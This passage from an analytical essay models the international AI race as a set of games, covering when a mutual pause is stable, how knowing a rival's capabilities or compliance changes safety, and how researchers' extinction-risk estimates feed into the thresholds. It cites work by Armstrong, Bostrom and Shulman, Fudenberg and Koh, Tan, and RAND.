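The philosophy teacher who wrote the post considers nine to one a conservative ratio, since a catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. One reader replied that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, because the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might also see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. The teacher doubted that many government officials think this way, but said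 company chiefs might. The ratio is partly a judgement about what matters, so evidence alone cannot settle it. Two governments that agreed the risk was 5 percent would be in different games if one thought a catastrophe was 9 times as bad as winning was good and the other thought it was 99 times as bad.

Losing may also be less bad than winning is good, for instance if the rival shares many of the loser's values. This does not move the dividing line, but it can remove any reason to negotiate when the risk is low. If losing is half as bad as winning is good, and *D* is still 9*W*, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is below about 3 percent.

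### How sure each side must be

Being above the line makes a pause possible, but a government that doubts its rival may still do better to race. Let *p* be the probability that B pauses. Compared with pausing, racing gains A an average of (1 − *q*)*W* whatever B does, since A either takes a prize it would have given up or turns a certain defeat into an even chance. Racing adds to the danger only if B would have paused, so its average cost is *pqD*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). With *D* = 9*W*, the formula gives these figures:

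| Risk that the winner loses control | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18% | 51% |
| 30% | 26% |

The post notes that Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by their own estimates. But at exactly 10 percent, a pause would require complete certainty about China. Just above 10 percent, an agreement is possible in theory, but any serious doubt would break it.

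A choice is risk-dominant if it is the better one when the other side is equally likely to race or pause. Racing is risk-dominant when the danger is below 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*), which is about 18 percent here, and pausing is risk-dominant above that. If the danger is between 10 and 18 percent, both governments would be better off pausing together, but each should race unless it has some reason to expect the other to pause. Above 18 percent, a government should pause unless it has some reason to expect its rival to race.

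Many American officials think they have such a reason. In September 2026 a Treasury official said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If *p* is zero, racing is the better choice at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Evidence that AI is dangerous rebuts this argument only if it also makes China more likely to pause.

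Like the earlier stag hunt, this argument depends on a second racer adding no danger. The model assumes that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Suppose instead that each side's AI could cause a catastrophe whichever finished first, and that the two risks were independent. Two racers with a 15 percent risk each would then create a combined risk of about 28 percent. With *D* = 9*W*, once the risk from each passed 11 percent, a country would do better to pause even if its rival raced. The stag hunt would exist only between 10 and 11 percent. If the loser's AI, once out of control, had only a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold for pausing alone would rise to 22 percent.

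Whether a winner could police every later project can therefore matter more than several percentage points of risk. Expecting the winner to gain a decisive advantage means assuming it could do this. People who doubt this assumption have less reason to fear coming second and more reason to fear adding another dangerous project.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far we have assumed that both sides estimate the risk equally. Suppose instead that the United States puts it at 30 percent and China at 5 percent, with *D* = 9*W* for both. The United States would pause if it thought China was at least 26 percent likely to pause too, but China will race in any case, so both race. Persuading China that the risk was 20 percent would change the outcome far more than persuading the United States that it was 40 percent.

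A pause can fail even when the two governments agree about the risk. Suppose each privately puts the risk at 15 percent but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other puts it at 5 percent. A government that believed the lower figure would race, so each thinks the other is at most 60 percent likely to pause. Each would pause only if it thought the other was at least 63 percent likely to do so, and therefore both race.

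Sharing their real estimates of the danger might not help the two governments, because one that intended to race would also claim to be alarmed, hoping its rival would pause. Test results that both governments can reproduce are more convincing. So is an accident that neither can deny, because each government would know that the other had seen it.

### A race that a lone racer can lose

In the model so far, a country that races alone is certain to win. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model has four variables:

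- the gap in capability between the two states
- the advantage of the winner over the loser
- the cost of a superintelligence that nobody controls, compared with the benefit of a safe win
- "technological uncertainty", which determines how far a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning

They fix the risk from racing at 15 percent and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify restraint. In their model, a state that pauses stays in the contest but accepts slower progress for the sake of safety. It can still win, so even a mutual pause ends with one side building superintelligence safely. Such a pause is closer to what Amodei means by pacing than to a halt.

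The model has four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma is one example.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe harmony.** A catastrophe would be so bad that both states pause without needing any assurance.
- **Subversion.** The leading state pauses, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

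For two equally capable states, the outcome changes from preemption to trust and then to harmony as the harm from a catastrophe increases. The table below converts Roussel and colleagues' formulas to the scale used earlier, which expresses that harm as a multiple of the benefit of winning. The top row shows the earlier model, and the other two rows show the lower and higher levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine.

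| Chance that a lone racer wins | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | Never |
| 82% | 4.2 | 19 |
| 68% | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Greater uncertainty makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions because a state gains less by racing. Racing against an equal that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 percent to 82 percent in the middle row, but only to 68 percent in the bottom row. In both rows, a state that wins by racing faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state also gives up less by pausing alone when uncertainty is greater. In the bottom row, it still wins 32 percent of the time, and because it would win safely, pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 10 percent.

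Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, one of the two states always succeeds, so the variable measures how much luck determines which one does. Doubt about whether anyone could succeed would reduce the expected prize and the expected danger by the same proportion, so it would not by itself favor a pause.

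A gap between the states makes agreement harder in a different way. Suppose uncertainty is at the lower level and the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The leader would pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing, because racing would risk a prize it would very likely win anyway. The trailing state would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least about nine times as bad as winning is good, compared with about four times when the states are equal. Below that threshold, the result is subversion. An agreement between unequal states may therefore have to offer the weaker one something besides safety, such as a share of the benefits.

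Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's order that year requiring companies to share safety test results. The polls show public concern, but Trump later cancelled Biden's order, which shows that a government can change course quickly even while researchers remain worried. The model depends on what governments believe, which can be judged only roughly from public concern.

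### Why RAND's models look less hopeful

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. The first country to develop it receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. Each country chooses whether to develop at normal speed or to accelerate and give less attention to reducing risk. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *c*.

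If a country accelerates while its rival develops at normal speed, its chance of being first rises by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to develop at normal speed or for both to accelerate. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 4, and *x* is 20 percent, the gain is 1.8. Countries that estimate the shared cost at 1 would both accelerate, while those that estimate it at 3 could agree not to.

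The RAND paper and the philosophy teacher's post have contradictory titles but compatible mathematics. If a lone racer is certain to win, so that *x* is zero, and *c* is the expected harm from a catastrophe, RAND's condition gives the same dividing line, *W*/(*W* + *D*). The two differ on which side of the line the world is on. The teacher thinks people running AI companies already see enough danger to make a pause possible. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's actions.

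Their result also depends on speed being useful. They note that a country that rushes might have small accidents that turn its public against AI and slow its development. Rushing would then gain a country less, and countries could cooperate at a lower level of danger.

Root's model, also for RAND, is more pessimistic because countries can sabotage each other as well as choose their speed. He finds that preemptive strikes, repeated rounds and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might enable all worsen the rivalry. He introduces shared risks only at the end, whereas Abraham and colleagues include a shared harm from the start, so cooperation is possible even in their simplest game.

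The two RAND papers also differ on repeated play. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Root finds the opposite, probably because his players have weapons that can cripple a rival, and a country crippled in one round may be unable to punish its attacker in the next. Fear of losing that ability would make each country more inclined to attack early.

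### What people say the risk is

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

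Well-known individuals often give higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the two highest figures in this table.

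| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Extinction | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
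| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

With *D* = 9*W*, these estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line. A government that accepted the survey's median of 5 percent would be in a prisoner's dilemma. One that accepted the mean would be in a stag hunt and would need to be 57 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. If it accepted Irving's figure, it would need to be only 11 percent sure. Officials could therefore use the same survey to support opposite policies, depending on whether they chose the median or the mean.

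The people closest to policy may already be more worried than American policy suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, its report on the survey, found that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. This question comes close to asking officials where their own dividing line is. They answered before the AI incidents of summer 2026, which the survey's lead author thought would have influenced the results. But the views of 111 people don't show what a government would do, and it is easier to state a threshold in a survey than to act on it when that means giving up a lead.

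### Why the estimates are weak inputs

Surveys of this kind depend heavily on who answers. About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the 2023 survey, and fewer than 3,000 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. People who attend an event about extinction are likely to be more worried than most, and when the organizers of a public one at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was about 50 percent, roughly three times the researchers' mean.

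Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares forecasts of when labor will be fully automated with forecasts of when AI will be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were more than 69 years apart. The two questions differ, but hardly enough to justify a gap that large. Estimates of extinction risk may be at least as sensitive to wording, since researchers cannot check them against past cases.

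Asking AI models instead does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey's question to 241 models and found a median of 10 percent, with 90 percent of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers varied much less than the researchers' had. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, including published estimates of this risk, so their answers are not 241 independent judgements.

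People inside AI companies know the systems well, but they may have reasons to give figures that are too high or too low. Many readers took Hubinger's statement as advertising for a powerful product shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote that executives express fear in private and soften their language in public. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If they are right, the fears are probably sincere, but they could still be mistaken, since nobody has built the technology yet.

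Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, they used known physics to calculate the risk and found it small. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses the number that way might revise it to 3 or 30 percent after one surprising experiment, and either change would be enough to move a government from one game to the other.

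Even an accurate estimate of extinction risk might be the wrong number for these models. In the model, *q* is the risk if someone builds superintelligence in a race, but the survey's 5 percent also covers futures in which nobody builds it or governments slow its development. If researchers thought there was a 50 percent chance that someone would build it in a race, and saw no danger otherwise, their 5 percent would imply a *q* of 10 percent. Williams's estimate is a better match for *q* because he made it conditional on no slowdown.

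A government considering an agreement also needs to know how dangerous AI would be if everyone kept the agreement. If racing carries a 15 percent risk and restraint eliminates it, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If the rivals would still build superintelligence under the agreement, but more slowly, cutting the risk only to 10 percent, a catastrophe would have to be at least 17 times as bad for the agreement to be stable. The case for slowing down therefore depends at least as much on what safety researchers could do with the extra time as on how dangerous the race is.

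## Does knowing a rival's progress make the race safer?

Learning how capable a rival's AI is can lead both sides to take less care, even when the information is accurate. A government could also learn how dangerous the technology is, or whether the rival is keeping a promise to slow down. Each kind of information affects the race differently, but advice to be transparent often doesn't distinguish between them.

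### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, the disaster harms every team equally.

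A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The previous section mostly assumed that a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning is good, which is equivalent to an enmity of only 0.2.

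Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

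With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. In the second case, the other team could overtake only by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the other team gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.3 is more than enough for full safety.

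### When teams know less

Armstrong and his co-authors compared this case with two others, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know nobody's, not even their own. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 know nothing, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take full precautions.

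A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer safety precautions the weaker it is, because a weak team is unlikely to win otherwise. With these numbers, its safety is half its capability. When both teams' capabilities are public, safety depends instead on the gap between them.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
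| 1.4 and 0.2 | 30% | 0% |

Two strong teams are fairly safe while each assumes it is probably well ahead, but they abandon most of their precautions if they discover they are almost level. Discovering that one team is far ahead makes the race safer, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and its rival has no reason to chase it. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are closely matched.

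The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give the average risk over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Know nothing | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but real competitors know something about their own abilities, so the practical choice is between secrecy and openness, the last two columns. Secrecy is safer when capability matters a great deal. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as the maximum capability rises. If capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever its rival is close, which becomes rare more slowly. Openness can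 be safer when enmity is lower, as in the second row. Halving enmity also reduces the risk whatever the teams know, as the first two rows show.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent when teams know nothing, because each team is less likely to win and its precautions are more likely to be wasted. When teams know everything, the risk rises from 42 to 67 percent, because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and the maximum is very high. At a maximum of 10, five teams are slightly safer than two, because it is unlikely that all five are weak. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to merge.

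### How much a small lead is worth

In this model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after accounting for its precautions wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6, and 99 percent at 50.

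In the model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. In the main numerical example, which has an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities become more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. When two states know they are level in a decisive race, either can turn an even chance of winning into near certainty with a tiny cut in safety, so each keeps undercutting the other. If luck matters more, the same cut barely changes the odds, so neither state gains much from it. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour less, since they do not expect to be level with their rival.

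Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases:

- **Public knowledge, small gap.** The United States had given its satellite programme low priority because it underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it hurried, failed in a December test and reached orbit in January.
- **Private knowledge, small gap.** South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race.
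- **Private knowledge, large gap.** The United States wrongly believed it was behind in missiles and rushed to build them.
- **Public knowledge, large gap.** Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted the non-proliferation treaty, since everyone can see how far behind they are.

These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because each has other explanations. Few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known about the programme. Countries that signed the non-proliferation treaty also received help with peaceful nuclear technology.

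The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can become more decisive as the technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American and British governments to believe that more effort would bring a bomb sooner. The United States then spent heavily to speed up the work.

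If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities is safer early in the race than near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned that hype about rapid progress could itself make states take more risks. Anthropic's forecast of 2028 makes the dangerous case more relevant. However, an unexpected discovery could still let a follower win, which would keep the race less decisive.

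A wide gap can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Related work by the same team, described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that expects to lose and would hate that outcome has little reason to wait until the technology is safe.

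A leader might therefore need to give a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, which can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. Both sides need to know roughly who is ahead to make such a pact, so knowing each other's capabilities can help them negotiate an end to a race, even when that knowledge would make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

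### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what two such firms would need to know about each other.

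In the model, two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits at its rival's expense, but it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. In the cases that matter here, the firms are in a stag hunt.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, coordination is easy. A firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. A delay makes stopping first less attractive, because the rival keeps pulling ahead and the risk of disaster continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, it becomes stable for both firms to race until disaster strikes.

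In one numerical example, if the time unit is a year, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is then stable only if a firm would take more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped. The limit is so long because stopping is worth so much that even a small chance of the rival noticing before disaster justifies stopping first.

Doubt about whether the rival is rational matters much more. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a "crazy type", Fudenberg and Koh's term for a firm that will never stop. The table uses the same example and assumes that each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational.

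| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What can happen between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | They race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | They can stop at once, and stopping first can pay |

At first, faster monitoring makes the race more dangerous because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When news is very slow, waiting would expose a firm to years of extra danger, so it does better to stop on an agreed date. When news is somewhat faster, waiting adds less danger, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. A firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough only when news is faster still.

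In this example, monitoring doesn't help at any speed if confidence is below about 5 percent. This minimum is low because the example assumes extreme danger, with a yearly disaster rate of 1. At a rate of 0.6, the firms' formulas give a minimum of about 13 percent. At either rate, monitoring can show that a rival has stopped but can't stop one that never intended to.

The model assumes that stopping is permanent, but a company or government that pauses can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could support an earlier stop but could also prolong a race. In the pacing model mentioned earlier, where firms can resume, they find that hiding internal progress for longer makes pacing harder to sustain.

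### Capability, danger and compliance

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and his co-authors studied what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens when firms learn whether a rival has stopped.

| What a competitor learns | When it helps | When it harms |
|---|---|---|
| How capable a rival is | One side is far ahead and the other is not very hostile, or luck matters a great deal | The sides are nearly level and a small lead decides the race |
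| How dangerous AI is | It persuades a sceptical rival that racing is too risky | The warning also shows rivals what AI can do |
| Whether a rival has slowed down | News arrives quickly enough for one side to follow the other | News arrives just quickly enough to make each side wait |

Information about danger can change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers different kinds of openness separately. He thinks openness about safety measures and developers' goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but he does not say this of every kind of openness.

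One disclosure can carry several kinds of information. When Anthropic explained why it was holding back its flaw-finding model, it gave governments a reason to worry, but it also told rivals that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one. The title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) names this problem. A company can reduce it by publishing how it tests for or prevents a danger, but not how it built the model.

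Compliance checks can also reveal how capable a company is. If an inspector reports a company's exact test scores, its rivals learn whether they are nearly level with it. They learn much less if the inspector reports only whether the company is within an agreed limit. But if every company is known to have reached the limit, they all know they are level. This is less dangerous while the agreement holds, because nobody can gain by cutting corners without breaking it, but if the agreement collapsed, the companies would know they were close together.

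A state may not be able to stay silent about its progress for long. A state that is well ahead has a reason to prove it, because a rival that sees no chance of catching up may give up. Once others expect a strong state to prove its strength, they take silence as a sign of weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar game between an attacker and a defender. An AI system that can reveal the defender's strength has every reason to do so when the defender is strong, so it cannot credibly promise to stay silent. As a result, the defender is worse off on average than it would be without the system.

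If competitors will eventually learn about each other, reducing what they stand to lose may work better than secrecy. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to Armstrong's model for the winner to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half of the prize to causes they value 60 percent as much as their own winnings. Losing then hurts less, so enmity falls to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. In their analysis, firms rarely wanted to abandon such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities, but the model assumes that the winner would honour it.

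## When does fear of being second override caution?

A company or government that can choose when to act can learn by waiting, which is a reason for caution that a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out. Suppose a project costs 10 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or 4. Starting now brings an average profit of 2. An investor who can learn the value by waiting a year will start only if it is 20, which raises the average profit to 5. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the project were equally likely to be worth 24 or nothing, starting now would still bring 2 on average, but waiting would bring 7.

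This calculation changes if a rival might take the whole project during the year. Waiting for the average profit of 5 is then better only if the chance of losing the project is below 60 percent. Above 60 percent, the investor should start at once, despite having learned nothing new. Acting earlier than one would like for fear that a rival will act first is called preemption. But the economist Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms facing enough uncertainty may each hold back while the other does.

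### A disaster that cancels out

These results suggest that a large enough disaster would make competitors wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if the disaster harmed everyone. In his model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the prize for controlling it, *V*, changes over time. Deploying costs *I*, and *p* now stands for the chance that the AI is safe. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the prize and the leader gets the rest. If it is not, both suffer damage *D*. Their average payoffs are:

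- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Leading becomes better than following once the prize reaches *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. *D* does not affect this threshold because the follower suffers the disaster too. Deploying is worth its risk to the leader only once the prize reaches (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*p*), the survival threshold. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With *I* = 1, *S* = 0.2, *p* = 0.8 and *D* = 20, it runs from about 2.1 to about 7.8.

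Suppose A plans to deploy when the prize reaches 7.8. B would rather lead than follow, so B plans to deploy at 7.7. A expects this and moves its plan forward to 7.6. They keep undercutting each other until they reach 2.1, where leading is no better than following. At that point each expects to lose about 3.7, although each would have got 0 if neither had deployed.

Doubling the damage to 40 raises the survival threshold to about 14 and leaves the preemption threshold at 2.1. Tan describes this as the suicide region growing with the danger. The players still deploy at the same point, but doing so is a worse mistake when the danger is greater.

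More time for research would help a great deal. Tan assumes that research improves safety with diminishing returns. If two years of research made the AI 80 percent likely to be safe, two more would make it 96 percent likely. The survival threshold would then fall to 2.3 and the preemption threshold to 1.7, nearly closing the gap between them. The gap would vanish once the AI was just over 98 percent likely to be safe, by a condition given in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026).

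### Whether someone will deploy anyway

The damage cancels out only because Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case where neither side deploys. Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway had the same gap. Tan's omission is deliberate, as he treats a rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins.

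Suppose instead that if A waits, there is some chance that B will never deploy either. The table uses the same numbers as before and shows how large the prize must be for A to do better by deploying than by waiting.

| Chance that the rival never deploys | Prize needed if *D* = 20 | Prize needed if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 37.5 |
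| 100% | 7.8 | 64.1 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes a very large disaster a strong reason to wait. Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He notes that a side that waits in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a war would do.

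Tan relies on the same assumption when he predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. He reasons that it would raise estimates of *D*, which cancels out. But if the rival has a 10 percent chance of holding back, raising *D* from 20 to 200 more than triples the prize needed to justify racing. If the disaster frightened both sides, the rival might also become more likely to hold back. OpenAI did pause its training after the Hugging Face incident, although a short pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the prize.

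Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose A believes its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and B's only 70 percent. By deploying first, A would cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which adds 2 to its expected payoff when *D* is 20. Deploying subtracts only 1, so A would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and says Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified competing in similar terms. Every rival can believe it is the most careful, but at most one is right. The argument also works only if the rival would otherwise deploy.

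Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One of his remedies is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the developer take account of the damage to both players, and Tan accepts that no company or state could pay that much. His other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of it would eliminate the suicide region.

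Kapelko objects that such remedies need an authority able to impose them, and none exists between states. He proposes a voluntary broker that would help AI laboratories share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on safety research. This could close the suicide region without coercing anyone. But the sharing would speed up AI development, and Kapelko shows that the scheme fails if too much of the safety research it funds also makes AI more capable.

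### Choosing a speed

Tan's players make one irreversible decision, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is how capable AI can be without danger, given current research and institutions, and it rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a yearly risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. The hazard may grow as that firm's capability rises further above the threshold.

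A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. The firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that a firm going at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to the growth of its own profits and takes 20 from its rival's. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

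| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

The lower limit is a hazard of 10 percent a year, above which the two firms together no longer gain from racing. Their profits grow by 20 percent a year when both race and by 10 percent when both pace, so below the limit the extra growth is worth the risk to them. They would race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Yet a hazard of 8 percent a year makes a disaster more likely than not within nine years. The rest of society might find that intolerable, but the firms in this model have only their profits to lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to others. If they don't, only outside rules can slow them when the hazard is below the limit.

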